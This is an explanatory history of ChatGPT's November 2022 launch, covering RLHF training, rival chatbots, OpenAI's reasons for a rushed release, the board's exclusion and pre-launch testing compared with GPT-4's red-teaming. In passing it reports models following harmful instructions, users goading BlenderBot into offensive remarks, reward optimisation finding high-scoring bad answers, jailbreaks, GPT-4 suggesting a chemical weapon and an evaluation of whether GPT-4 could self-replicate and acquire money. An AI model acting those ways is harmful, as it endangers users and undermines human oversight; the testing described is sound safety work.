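# The launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the industry rush that followed

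## What ChatGPT was and what already existed in November 2022

ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that answers typed messages in ordinary language. OpenAI, an artificial-intelligence company in San Francisco, released it to the public for free on 30 November 2022, with little publicity. It drew far more users than the company expected, and by the end of March 2023 Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and the Chinese search company Baidu had all released their own chatbots. Little of the underlying technology was new at launch. OpenAI had been selling closely related models to software developers for months, and several other companies had built comparable systems, some of which the public could already try.

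### The language model underneath

A large language model is a computer system trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It computes how likely each possible next word (or piece of a word) is to follow a passage, picks one, adds it to the passage and starts again. Repeating this a few hundred times produces an essay or an answer. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, and their count is a rough measure of the model's size. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters.

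Before ChatGPT, OpenAI's customers used these models through an application programming interface, or API. The API lets a developer's program send text to OpenAI's servers and get back the model's continuation, so the developer can build the model into another product. API customers could also type to a model directly on a web page called the Playground, but OpenAI did not market it to the general public.

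A model that only predicts web text is an awkward assistant. It may well respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Developers correct this with fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on a much smaller, chosen set of examples. The fine-tuning method behind ChatGPT is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

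### RLHF in three steps

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described how OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3 to produce models they called InstructGPT. After a screening test, the researchers hired about 40 contractors for the work through the freelance site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI.

The contractors began by writing the replies that the model should have given to a set of prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate these replies. They used about 13,000 prompts, some that customers had typed into the Playground and some that the contractors made up.

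Next came rankings. The model produced between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and a contractor put them in order from best to worst. Nine ranked answers contain 36 pairwise comparisons, so this yields a lot of information per prompt, and the researchers did it for about 33,000 prompts. On these comparisons they trained a second, smaller model, the reward model, which takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a single number r(x, y). Training makes the following quantity as small as possible, on average over all the pairs:

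−log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

Here y₁ is the answer the contractor preferred, y₂ is the other answer, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The quantity is close to zero when the preferred answer scores far above the other, and it grows when the reward model ranks them in the wrong order. After training, the gap between two scores estimates the odds that a person would prefer one answer to the other.

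The last step is optimisation against that reward. The model from the first step answered some 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation adjusted the parameters so that high-scoring answers became more likely. No human wrote or ranked anything at this stage. The danger is that the reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement, and enough optimisation will turn up answers that score well and read badly. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had the model maximise the reward minus a penalty:

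r(x, y) − β log( p(y|x) / q(y|x) )

In this expression, p is the probability that the model being trained assigns to the answer, q is the probability that the model from the first step assigned to it, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from that earlier model. The researchers could then collect new rankings of the improved model's answers and repeat the process.

Human raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and they preferred even a 1.3-billion-parameter version to the full GPT-3. On tasks such as summaries, where the answer should use only what the user had supplied, InstructGPT's output contained invented information 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. Measures of social bias did not improve, and scores on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation fell until the researchers mixed some of the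 original training back in. To check whether the 40 contractors were simply rewarding their own taste, Ouyang and colleagues also tested a separate group who had supplied no training data, and that group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

### What OpenAI changed for ChatGPT

In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) called ChatGPT a "sibling model" to InstructGPT and said it had used the same methods with slightly different data. OpenAI started with a model from the GPT-3.5 series, an updated GPT-3 that had finished training in early 2022. For the example answers, trainers now wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT examples, converted into dialogue. For the rankings, it took conversations between trainers and the chatbot, picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, generated several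 alternatives and had the trainers rank them.

That was a substantial change. Chat had made up only 8.4% of the customer prompts behind InstructGPT's rankings, while requests to generate a piece of text had made up nearly half. InstructGPT's trainers had also put helpfulness first, even where a request might be harmful, and had left the question of refusals for later work. ChatGPT, by contrast, refused some requests. In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, a set of interviews for MIT Technology Review (Heaven, 2023), Jan Leike, who then led the OpenAI team working on making models do what their users want, said raters were to favour a model that asks a follow-up question when a request is unclear, makes plain that it is an AI system and declines tasks it is not supposed to do. Nobody had written in the stock phrase "As a language model trained by OpenAI", which emerged from this process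 because raters ranked it highly.

The other novelty was the web page itself. Using it took no more skill than sending a text message, and The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* noted at the launch that anyone with an OpenAI account could use it for free.

The model's performance on tests had barely changed. John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI who worked on ChatGPT, told Heaven that raw capabilities "as assessed by standard benchmarks, don't actually differ substantially between the models". Leike added that the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year. Both were recalling a product they had helped build, and the launch post gave no benchmark scores to check their accounts against. Their accounts do fit the InstructGPT results, in which human preference rose sharply while test scores stayed flat or fell slightly.

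According to a Scale AI post quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly*, OpenAI had fine-tuned the older model text-davinci-002 only to imitate human-written answers and model answers that had scored well. Its successor, text-davinci-003, was trained with full RLHF and came out in the same week as ChatGPT. So although the base model was old, GPT-3.5 with all three steps applied seems to have reached paying developers and the public at almost the same time.

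OpenAI also had a stronger model, GPT-4, when it released ChatGPT. GPT-4 had finished training in August 2022, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, and was being tested when ChatGPT came out. The survey *One Small Step for Generative AI, One Giant Leap for AGI* (2023) reports that GPT-4 scored in the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, scored in the bottom tenth.

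OpenAI warned in its launch post that ChatGPT sometimes writes plausible but false answers, a failure researchers call hallucination, and gave three reasons this is hard to fix. Reinforcement learning had no source of truth to check answers against. Training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly. The example answers used in training reflected what the human writer knew rather than what the model had learned, so imitating them could teach it to make claims it had no basis for. OpenAI also acknowledged that the model was wordy, guessed at unclear requests when it should have asked for clarification, and would sometimes follow harmful instructions.

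### What rivals had by then

Google had a dialogue model called LaMDA, with up to 137 billion parameters. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) reported in *LaMDA* that they trained it on 1.56 trillion words, which took 1,024 of Google's own AI chips about 58 days. For safety, LaMDA used a different method from RLHF. It wrote several candidate replies, a classifier trained on the judgements of paid raters removed the unsafe ones, and the system picked the best of the rest. The public could try LaMDA only through three limited demonstrations, which Google (2022) offered in an app called AI Test Kitchen. One described imaginary places, another broke a goal into smaller tasks, and the third talked only about dogs.

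Two of LaMDA's creators, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had left Google to get such models to more people. Their start-up, Character.AI, released a public test version in September 2022. Users could talk to imitations of famous people or create their own characters, and a notice always reminded them that everything the characters said was made up. The service logged hundreds of thousands of interactions in its first three weeks, according to The Spokesman-Review's *‘Chat’ with Musk, Trump or Xi*.

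On paper, the nearest precedent for ChatGPT came from Meta, the owner of Facebook. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a chatbot with 175 billion parameters that could search the internet and store notes from earlier in a conversation. Meta put it on a public web page for adults in the United States in August 2022, almost four months before ChatGPT. It also released the model for others to use and planned to improve it with what people typed. Users quickly goaded the chatbot into offensive remarks, and it never became a mass product. A public chat page alone was evidently not enough to attract a mass audience, which lends some weight to the view of Liam Fedus, another of ChatGPT's builders, that ChatGPT's conversational training data had made a big difference.

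Meta tried again in November with Galactica, a model for scientific work whose training data included 48 million papers. It did well on tests, and *Galactica* (2022) reports a score of 20.4% on a set of hard mathematics problems, compared with 8.8% for a much larger Google model. But the public demonstration also produced confident scientific nonsense, and Meta took it down on 17 November after three days of criticism. A year later, Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president for AI research, said in VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023) that people had expected a product when Galactica was a research project. ChatGPT was released two weeks after Meta withdrew the demonstration, and it also made things up.

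Two more chatbots existed but were not available to the public. DeepMind, a laboratory owned by Google's parent company, had recently presented Sparrow, which was trained on human feedback and could look things up online. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, had a chatbot called Claude that it was keeping for safety research. Anthropic trained the first version in spring 2022, according to its *Core Views on AI Safety*, but finished it that summer, according to *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile for TIME.

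### Four terms for releasing a model

OpenAI called ChatGPT a *research preview*, meaning a public release that the company presents as an experiment and hopes to learn from before it has a finished product. On launch day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described it as an "early demo" and "very much a research release" in a thread that the software developer Willison (2025) has reprinted. The label lowers expectations but does not limit who can use the system.

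*Red-teaming* means having people try to make a system misbehave, so that its makers find the faults before others do. Google had product experts do this with LaMDA, and they found subtle harmful outputs that earlier testing had missed.

In a *staged release*, a company opens a model to growing groups of users and checks the results between steps. Google released AI Test Kitchen this way. SiliconANGLE's *Google begins rolling out its AI Test Kitchen machine learning app* (2022) reported that Google took requests for access and let in small groups in the United States from late August 2022. Google began a gradual opening in New Zealand in October.

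*Iterative deployment* is OpenAI's name for its policy of releasing systems early and correcting them based on what happens in use. The launch post presented ChatGPT as the latest step in that policy, after GPT-3 and the programming model Codex. Unlike the steps in a staged release, these steps can be whole products. OpenAI tested ChatGPT privately with a limited group, then opened it to anyone who signed up.

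### Timeline, August 2022 to March 2023

- **August 2022:** GPT-4 finishes training at OpenAI. Meta puts BlenderBot 3 online, and on 25 August Google starts admitting users to AI Test Kitchen.
- **September 2022:** Character.AI opens its test version to the public.
- **15–17 November 2022:** Meta releases the Galactica demonstration and withdraws it.
- **30 November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
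- **6–7 February 2023:** Google announces a chatbot called Bard. A day later Microsoft presents a new version of its search engine Bing with a chatbot built on an OpenAI model.
- **24 February 2023:** Meta releases Llama, a family of language models, to researchers who apply for access.
- **14 March 2023:** OpenAI releases GPT-4. On the same day Anthropic introduces Claude, at first in a closed test, as The Decoder's *Anthropic introduces Claude, an AI assistant trained by an AI* reported.
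- **16 March 2023:** Baidu presents Ernie Bot.
- **21 March 2023:** Google opens Bard to people on a waiting list in the United States and Britain.

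## Why OpenAI released it within two weeks

In the autumn of 2022, OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-4 early the next year, along with a few chatbots that would let the public try it. In mid-November, executives told staff to first release a free chatbot built on the older GPT-3.5, and to do so within two weeks. People who worked there have since given at least six reasons for the change. Some spoke anonymously within months of the launch, while others spoke by name years later, after ChatGPT had made the company famous.

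### The chatbot on the shelf

The project was about a year old by then. The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024), based on interviews with four members of the ChatGPT team, traces it to December 2021 and WebGPT, an OpenAI tool that searched the internet and wrote answers. The team liked WebGPT's conversational format and began building something similar for GPT-3.5. Kahn (2023) reports in Fortune's *The inside story of ChatGPT* that the work began in early 2022 for a research purpose, to give OpenAI a steady supply of feedback from conversations for its reinforcement learning.

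Months of private testing did not clearly show whether people wanted the chatbot. The team shared a prototype with about 50 friends and family members, and Nick Turley, ChatGPT's head of product, emailed each of them daily. Liam Fedus recalled that about 10% of them, or about five people, used it every day. Two testers, both company founders, talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (September 2026), Brockman recalled about 200 testers whom the company had to pay, though he may have had a different group in mind. He had told Kahn in January 2023 that testers did not know what they were supposed to talk to the chatbot about, whereas Fedus told Heaven that the private test had given the team confidence. Both accounts could be right, because most testers were lukewarm and a handful were hooked, and nobody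 could tell in advance which group the public would resemble.

OpenAI therefore looked for something narrower. The team considered tools for meetings, writing or coding, and for a while tried to build expert chatbots for particular professions, but it lacked the right data to train them. Forbes, as quoted by Willison, reported in February 2023 that Altman and his colleagues had shelved the general chatbot in autumn 2022 to concentrate on the specialised ones. They came back to it in November, after the alternatives had failed to catch on even inside the company. Brockman told Kahn that returning to ChatGPT was almost a "Hail Mary", a long shot taken when there are no better options.

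The "two weeks" in most accounts are the time between the decision to launch and the opening of the public website. OpenAI had already trained the model for conversation and built an interface that testers could use. Christina Kim, a researcher on the team, told The Verge that much of the system was built when the sprint began, but that nobody had tested its security. Turley has said that weeks before the launch "we hadn't started on the project yet", which makes sense only if he meant the public product. The team kept that product small. For instance, it left out a history of past conversations, although it expected people to want one, and this was the first thing users requested.

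### The order in mid-November

Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, published the first detailed account of the decision on 3 February 2023. *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* (Picciano, 2023) reprinted the column in full. Roose had spoken to current and former OpenAI employees who asked for anonymity because they did not have permission to talk. OpenAI declined to comment or make anyone available for interview.

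According to Roose, an executive announced in mid-November that the company would release "Chat with GPT-3.5" for free in two weeks. This confused some employees, who had been working towards GPT-4 all year. ChatGPT came out 13 days later. If that count is exact, the order went out on 17 November, the day Meta withdrew Galactica. Almost two years after Roose's column, people interviewed on the record by The Verge also said the final decision was made two weeks before the end of the month. They cancelled their Thanksgiving plans to meet the date.

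OpenAI's executives had argued over whether to release the chatbot at all. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told CNBC in December 2023 that they had spent an entire meeting on the question some weeks before the launch. According to OODA Loop's summary of his account, some doubted that it was worth the company's time. OpenAI had a limited number of the processors that run such models, and it saw itself as a supplier to developers and businesses. Other staff wanted to wait for GPT-4, or at least for something more polished. Chatbots also had a poor record. OpenAI had shown one at Microsoft's Build conference earlier that year to almost no reaction, BlenderBot had flopped, and Galactica's failure was days old or still under way.

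Fedus and Kim credit John Schulman with the deciding vote and say Altman joined him in pushing for an early release. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, from March 2025, Altman gave himself the larger role, saying that most people were against the idea until "finally I just said, 'Let's do it'". Both accounts could be true, since Schulman may well have won the argument within the team and still needed the chief executive's approval.

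Altman's dates are harder to accept. He thought he had made the decision shortly after Thanksgiving, which fell on 24 November. But in the same answer he remembered returning from a trip to find the team ready to launch within a day, under a name he immediately rejected. The team had cancelled its Thanksgiving to meet a deadline, so it already had orders to launch by then. Altman was probably remembering the late change of name to ChatGPT, which Turley also dates to about the day before the launch.

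### Fear of a rival

Roose's sources gave two reasons for the change of plan. The one that has attracted the most attention is that some of OpenAI's top executives worried other companies would upstage them by releasing chatbots before GPT-4 was ready.

According to *Empire of AI* (May 2025) by Karen Hao, a journalist who has reported on OpenAI for years, OpenAI hurried to release ChatGPT because of an internal rumour that Anthropic would soon release a chatbot. Anthropic did have a chatbot, Claude, but had no plans to release it soon.

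This explanation relies heavily on anonymous sources. Hao and Roose may also have shared some sources, since both relied on insiders at a company of a few hundred employees. Hendrix (2023), in *The Saga at OpenAI*, notes that an earlier article on the company by Hao and Charlie Warzel, for The Atlantic, drew on interviews with ten current and former staff. The two accounts therefore can't be counted as independent confirmations. The Verge also mentions the fear of competitors, but it cites The New York Times rather than its own interviewees. Altman, Brockman, Turley and Mark Chen, now OpenAI's chief research officer, have all described the decision in long interviews without mentioning a rival.

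One document from the time is an email Altman sent to OpenAI's board on 1 October 2022 about releasing a language model roughly as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He wanted to release it soon, "before Stability or someone else does". Stability AI was the company behind Stable Diffusion, a free image generator that had become hugely popular that autumn. Altman added that such a release would help discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it harder for new efforts to get funding. The email became public in a lawsuit in 2026, and Willison's *26 posts tagged “sam-altman”* reproduces the passage. It shows that Altman was timing releases with competitors in mind about six weeks before the order, but it concerns a different product, so it cannot prove why OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Forbes also gave the excitement around Stable Diffusion as one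 reason OpenAI released the chatbot, which it had shelved.

### What the executives say

Roose's anonymous sources gave feedback as the other reason. The executives thought that releasing an old model quickly would show them how to improve the new one. Turley and Chen gave a similar account in a July 2025 episode of OpenAI's own podcast (OpenAI, 2025). Turley said the team had been "adamant to get feedback and data as quickly as we could". He said two more weeks of training might have produced a better model, but he was glad they had not waited. Chen said that no single level of ability makes a model useful to everyone, so the company has to release it and watch, because private debate cannot settle when it is ready.

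Altman gave a different reason in 2025. He had begun to worry that if the public first saw GPT-4 and the chat interface together, people would feel that a computer had passed the Turing test, which requires a machine to converse so well that a judge cannot tell it from a person. He wanted to spread out the shock by releasing the interface with a weaker model first and GPT-4 later. He also thought chat would appeal to young people, who already spent much of their time texting. Lightcap similarly recalled that Altman had strongly advocated "just trying it" because he saw something personal in exchanging text with a model.

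Brockman said in 2026 that OpenAI released ChatGPT when it did to load-test its systems for serving a language model to the public before GPT-4 arrived. He said GPT-4 was clearly going to be the important product.

This is the least convincing of the reasons, at least as a main motive. Brockman offered it almost four years after the launch, which he had described quite differently in early 2023. He told Kahn he had been among those who did not know whether it would work, and he told Forbes that nobody at the company had thought the chatbot was really useful. He also described the plan as if GPT-4 had always been due in March, when it came out, but Altman says that in November they still expected to launch it in January. In 2025 Altman agreed that using the weaker model had helped OpenAI cope with demand, but he described this as something that turned out to be important, not something they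 had planned. Engineers may well have welcomed a rehearsal, but they had prepared little for it, since Turley recalls that "nothing was really set up to run a product".

Altman also wanted the chatbot out before the holidays, which Turley called a "natural forcing function". Andrew Mayne, who hosts the podcast and attended a meeting about the launch in 2022, recalled that projects that missed a certain point in November tended to slip to February.

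Kahn also suggested, as something "a cynic" might think, that OpenAI wanted to impress investors. It was raising money at the time, and in January 2023 Microsoft committed up to $10 billion. OpenAI said the timing was a coincidence, and nothing beyond the dates supports the suggestion. The low expectations inside the company count against it, since few people would try to impress investors with a product they expected to flop.

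### Why November

Most of these motives are compatible. Getting feedback, introducing people to GPT-4 more gently and testing the servers were all reasons to release something before GPT-4, and they would no longer apply once it was out. GPT-4 was due in January, after the holidays, so OpenAI had only a few weeks in which an early release would be useful. The tight schedule could therefore explain the two-week deadline even if OpenAI wasn't trying to beat a rival.

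The schedule does not explain why the executives changed their minds in mid-November. GPT-4 had finished training three months earlier, so OpenAI could have seen in September that releasing a GPT-3.5 chatbot would bring in feedback and make the later launch of GPT-4 less abrupt. It would also have had much more time to prepare the chatbot. Instead, it shelved the project. Something must have happened in the autumn to reverse that decision.

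The best-documented change is the failure of the specialised chatbots. Brockman described it on the record within two months of the launch, and he had little reason to invent it because it does not flatter OpenAI. The failure left the company with a finished general chatbot and nothing better to release before GPT-4. The Anthropic rumour would explain the sudden deadline more directly, but the evidence for it is weaker.

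The named executives' silence about the rumour is weak evidence against it. OpenAI presented itself as a company founded to develop AI safely, so its leaders were unlikely to volunteer that they had rushed out a product because of gossip about a competitor. By the time Altman, Turley, Chen and Brockman gave these interviews, the company was also defending itself in court against the charge that it had abandoned its original purpose. The anonymous employees may have had their own motives. Roose's column mentions critics who thought the company's competitive spirit had come at the expense of its original aims, and some of his sources may have agreed.

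Rivalry probably helped set the date, but it probably wasn't the only reason for the release. Altman's October email makes the worry about rivals believable, and Roose reported it only two months after the events. But his sources also named feedback as a reason, and the plan that the order replaced would also have released chatbots to the public within a few months.

### Bets on the number of users

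The decision looks more reckless in hindsight than it did to the people who made it, because almost none of them expected a large audience. In an internal Slack poll, most OpenAI employees guessed that ChatGPT would get between 10,000 and 50,000 users. Someone suggested a million, and others replied that this was wildly optimistic. The Atlantic's article, as quoted by Willison (2023), describes a betting pool on the number of users in the first week, in which the highest guess was 100,000. The poll and the pool may have been separate, or the person who suggested a million may not have bet on it. ChatGPT passed a million users in five days.

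Turley has said he would not have wanted to ship right before a holiday week if he had known how big it would be. He expected to launch, go home, and come back to read what people had made of it. According to The Atlantic, the launch was such a minor event within OpenAI that many employees not directly involved, including people who worked on safety, did not notice it.

The people at OpenAI who worried about a rival's chatbot were not necessarily the ones who bet on modest results for ChatGPT. Roose attributed the fear to "some" top executives, while the polls recorded the views of staff. Altman says he expected the chatbot to do well, but at an event in January 2023 he said he would have expected about a tenth of the attention it received.

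Doubts lasted until the evening before the launch. Chen recalled on the podcast that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the model ten difficult questions that night and found perhaps five of the answers acceptable. Chen said this led to a real discussion about whether to go ahead. The score may not be exact, since Chen was telling a story he called famous within the company, but Sutskever has confirmed the general impression. Best of AI's *OpenAI cofounder surprised by ChatGPT's massive success* (2023), a summary of a Business Insider report, says he admitted underestimating ChatGPT because it could not answer questions accurately.

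Sutskever's questions were a quick check by one expert, separate from the team's security testing during the sprint. According to Chen, the worry that evening was whether the model was good enough to interest anyone. He and Brockman both say insiders misjudged the public's interest because people who build models quickly get used to each new one. After three months with GPT-4, insiders mainly saw the faults of GPT-3.5, but the public had no GPT-4 to compare it with.

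### How the board found out

OpenAI's for-profit business answered to a nonprofit board that was supposed to keep the company to its mission. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever sat on that board and knew about the launch, but at least one outside director did not.

Helen Toner, an OpenAI director until November 2023, said in a video deposition that she had found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. The court played the deposition on 6 May 2026 in Musk v. Altman, a case that OpenAI cofounder Elon Musk brought over the company's conversion into a for-profit business and lost, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reported from the courtroom that learning of it this way had not surprised Toner, because she was used to the board "not being very informed about things". It led her to believe that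 Altman was not motivated to help the directors oversee the company. *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (Daily Journal, 2026) described her testimony as applying to the nonprofit board as a whole.

*We Learned About ChatGPT on Twitter*, by Márquez, had covered the claim about two years before it was made under oath at the trial. A second witness, Shivon Zilis, another former director, said the "entire board" had voiced "extreme concern" that the launch took place without any communication with the board, and that this was the first concern about Altman she raised internally.

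Neither witness was neutral. Toner was one of the directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023, days before he returned. Zilis works for Neuralink, one of Musk's companies, and is the mother of four of his children, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Robertson and colleagues noted that her answers in court often differed slightly from those in her deposition. But the two witnesses' accounts agree on the main point, and Toner had no evident stake in Musk winning.

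Altman's reply did not address Toner's specific statement about the launch. Musk's lawyer listed Toner among several witnesses who had testified that Altman lied to them or misled them, and asked Altman whether he agreed with their assessments. The Mendocino Voice reported that Altman said he was not aware of what they had said, but that he did not agree.

The most charitable explanation is that Altman did not think the launch important enough to report. It used a model family that OpenAI already sold to developers, and his staff were betting on tens of thousands of users. The October email shows that he did not keep all release plans from the board, but it also makes the omission harder to excuse. He had told the directors about a small model that the company might release at some point, and then did not tell them about a chatbot that it was about to open to everyone. Lightcap's story also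 weakens the charitable explanation. Lightcap remembered the executive meeting because Altman, who usually moves quickly from one topic to the next, spent all of it on the chatbot, which Lightcap said "meant it was important".

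## What was tested before the launch

OpenAI tested ChatGPT in several ways before releasing it, but almost everything known about those tests comes from what its makers said afterwards, usually in a sentence or two. The fullest account is in the interviews that Jan Leike, John Schulman and Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, gave to Heaven about three months after the launch.

### The checks

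Christina Kim told The Verge (2024) that red-teaming took up much of the two-week sprint. Leike said that "everybody at OpenAI" tried to break the model. He can't have meant this literally, because some safety staff did not notice the launch. Staff red-teaming is a good way to find out whether a determined user can get the model to write something it should refuse, but it is limited by what the testers know. A software engineer can easily see that the model has written a racist joke, but probably can't judge whether its advice on a drug dose is dangerous.

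Leike said outside groups did "the same kind of thing", but he did not say who they were, how many took part or how long they spent. OpenAI already had outside experts testing GPT-4 that autumn and may have asked some of them to try ChatGPT too. But the published accounts of their work are about GPT-4, even where a headline calls it ChatGPT.

OpenAI also gave early access to trusted users, who sent in feedback. They could report mistakes and annoyances that came up in real work. They were less likely to reveal how people would abuse the system, since OpenAI had picked users it trusted.

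The longest check was the private beta test, which ran for months, though its size is uncertain. Schulman told Kara Manke of the University of California, Berkeley, that it involved perhaps 30 or 40 friends and family members. The Verge put the number at about 50, and Brockman remembered 200 paid testers. A beta test shows how people use a chatbot when they haven't been told to attack it, but a group this small will miss rare faults. If 200 testers had 50 conversations each, or 10,000 in total, a fault that occurs in one conversation in 100,000 would have about a 10% chance of appearing, and the tester would still have to recognise and report it. In a service with 10 million conversations a day, the same fault would occur about 100 times a day.

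Finally, OpenAI ran what Schulman called "limited evaluations". An evaluation usually scores a model's answers to a fixed set of prompts, so two models can be compared directly. Schulman said the team worried most about the model making things up, and that these tests showed ChatGPT to be a bit more factual and safer than other models. He did not say which tests OpenAI ran or how large the difference was.

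As OpenAI described them, these checks all tested how the model behaved in a conversation, not what would happen if millions of people started using it at once.

### The argument from GPT-3.5

OpenAI judged the results against models it had already released. Heaven wrote that the team prepared for this release no differently, since it had built ChatGPT with familiar techniques and thought the bar for earlier models was high enough. Schulman said ChatGPT had to be better than InstructGPT and similar models on factuality and other safety issues. Agarwal described a slightly lower bar. She said the testers had found unwanted outputs, but only of kinds that GPT-3.5 also produced, so the risk "felt fine" for a research preview.

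In practice, then, ChatGPT passed if it was no worse than GPT-3.5. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. People outside OpenAI could already use GPT-3.5.
2. Their use of it had shown that it was safe enough.
3. ChatGPT produced no new kinds of bad answer, and it produced the old kinds no more often.
4. Releasing a model that is no worse than one already in safe use does not add an unacceptable amount of harm.

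It follows that ChatGPT was safe enough to release. Schulman and Agarwal stated versions of the first three premises but not the fourth, which the conclusion also needs.

Developers, at least, had been able to use similar models for months before the launch. But ChatGPT's closest relative, text-davinci-003, reached them only in the week ChatGPT came out, so nobody had months of experience with the public using that model.

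The second premise depends on who had been using GPT-3.5. OpenAI was a small business in 2022, with projected revenue of just under $30 million, according to documents seen by Kahn, and its customers were largely developers. A company that builds the model into a tool for writing advertisements uses it for a narrow task, and has its own reasons to stop it from embarrassing people. A good record with such customers is evidence, but it is weaker evidence about use by teenagers, or by people who are ill and looking for advice.

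The third premise is plausible because it fits the earlier results for InstructGPT, which invented information about half as often as GPT-3, and because Agarwal said ChatGPT had learned to refuse many requests. However, a comparison on the same prompts only partly tests the premise, because people ask a chatbot different things. They argue with it, confide in it and ask it to play a role, and they can try again as soon as it refuses.

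The fourth premise is the weakest. A rough way to write the harm done by bad answers is

harm = N × r × s

where N is the number of conversations, r is the share of them that contain a seriously bad answer, and s is the average damage that such an answer does. OpenAI's comparison with GPT-3.5 was about r.

Suppose, for illustration, that people have 100,000 conversations a day with GPT-3.5 through developers' products, and that one in 1,000 contains a seriously bad answer. That makes 100 bad answers a day. If ChatGPT is equally reliable but has 10 million conversations a day, it will pass OpenAI's test and still give 10,000 bad answers a day. To get back to 100, its rate of bad answers would have to fall to one in 100,000.

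No safety training of the time came close to offsetting a hundredfold increase in use. OpenAI later reported that GPT-4, after months of work, was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to comply with requests for forbidden content. If all the bad answers in the example were responses to such requests, an 82% reduction would leave 1,800 a day, enough to offset roughly a fivefold increase in use.

The other two terms, r and s, can also change. A public website attracts people who try to break it for fun, which raises r, although many of the bad answers they get will do no harm beyond an embarrassing screenshot. A better model can raise s, which is more worrying. In its system card for GPT-4, published in March 2023, OpenAI warned that invented answers can become more dangerous as models become more truthful, because users stop checking. It also wrote that excessive trust probably increases with a model's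 capability and reach. These warnings are hard to reconcile with the idea that a slightly more factual chatbot must be at least as safe as its predecessor, whoever is using it.

The argument works better for skilled, deliberate misuse than for harms from casual use, such as a student handing in a generated essay or a patient believing a confident mistake. Someone determined to write malware, and competent enough to use the API, could already get help from GPT-3.5, so ChatGPT gave them little that was new. But few casual users would have opened a developer account to use the model.

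OpenAI may still have been right to release ChatGPT, since the benefits also grow with the number of conversations. Its staff expected tens of thousands of users. At that size, ChatGPT would have been a modest addition to what developers were already doing, and the comparison with GPT-3.5 would have been a reasonable shortcut. But OpenAI did not limit its conclusion to a release of that size. It opened the site to anyone who signed up, and so applied the argument to a much larger release than its staff expected.

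### What GPT-4 got

By contrast, OpenAI held GPT-4 back for about seven months after training, and says it spent six of them on safety research, risk assessment and revisions. It then published the results in a system card, a document that describes a model's risks and how the developer tested for and addressed them.

In August 2022, OpenAI started recruiting outside experts, eventually more than 50, in fields including chemistry, biological and nuclear risks, cybersecurity, disinformation, law, education and healthcare. In each round of testing, OpenAI guessed where the worst risks lay, had the experts probe those areas, changed the model or its safeguards, and had them try again. In *'The risk surface is massive'* (Smith, 2023), Paul Röttger, a specialist in online hate speech, describes asking the model for things such as terrorist recruitment messages and advice on self-harm, reporting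 the harmful answers, and later repeating his prompts to see whether it now refused.

Murgia (2023) spoke to more than a dozen of the experts for *OpenAI's red team*, in the Financial Times, and reported that the experts spent 10 to 40 hours each and that most of those interviewed earned about $100 an hour. If those figures were typical of all 50, the exercise took 500 to 2,000 hours and cost at most about $200,000 in fees. OpenAI expected to spend $416 million on computing and data in 2022, according to Kahn, so it could have afforded a similar exercise for ChatGPT. But two weeks was too short for several rounds of testing and correction.

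The experts found problems that general testing might easily have missed. Andrew White, a chemical engineer, got GPT-4 to suggest a compound that could serve as a chemical weapon. With tools for searching the scientific literature and supplier catalogues, the model also found somewhere to have the compound made. Roya Pakzad tested the model in Farsi and English and found that it invented more names, numbers and events in Farsi. A separate organisation, the Alignment Research Center, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new servers and acquire money without human help, and concluded that it could not.

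OpenAI also compared GPT-4 with its predecessor, GPT-3.5. On prompts that tend to draw out abusive text, GPT-4 produced toxic output 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. It scored 19 percentage points higher at avoiding invented facts in answers to general questions. When users asked about sensitive subjects such as medicine or self-harm, it followed OpenAI's policies 29% more often.

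OpenAI listed many of the programme's gaps. Most of the testers had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and Murgia reports that only one was African. OpenAI built and tested the safeguards mainly in English. The Alignment Research Center had only earlier versions of GPT-4 and could not train them further for the task, so its result was preliminary. Users could still jailbreak GPT-4 at launch.

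The difference in treatment has a reasonable explanation. GPT-4 was much more capable than anything OpenAI had released, so the company could not argue, as it could for ChatGPT, that people already had something similar. OpenAI gave the most scrutiny to the model with new abilities, which makes sense if abilities are the main source of risk, but it did not give similar scrutiny to ChatGPT as a new way of reaching the public.

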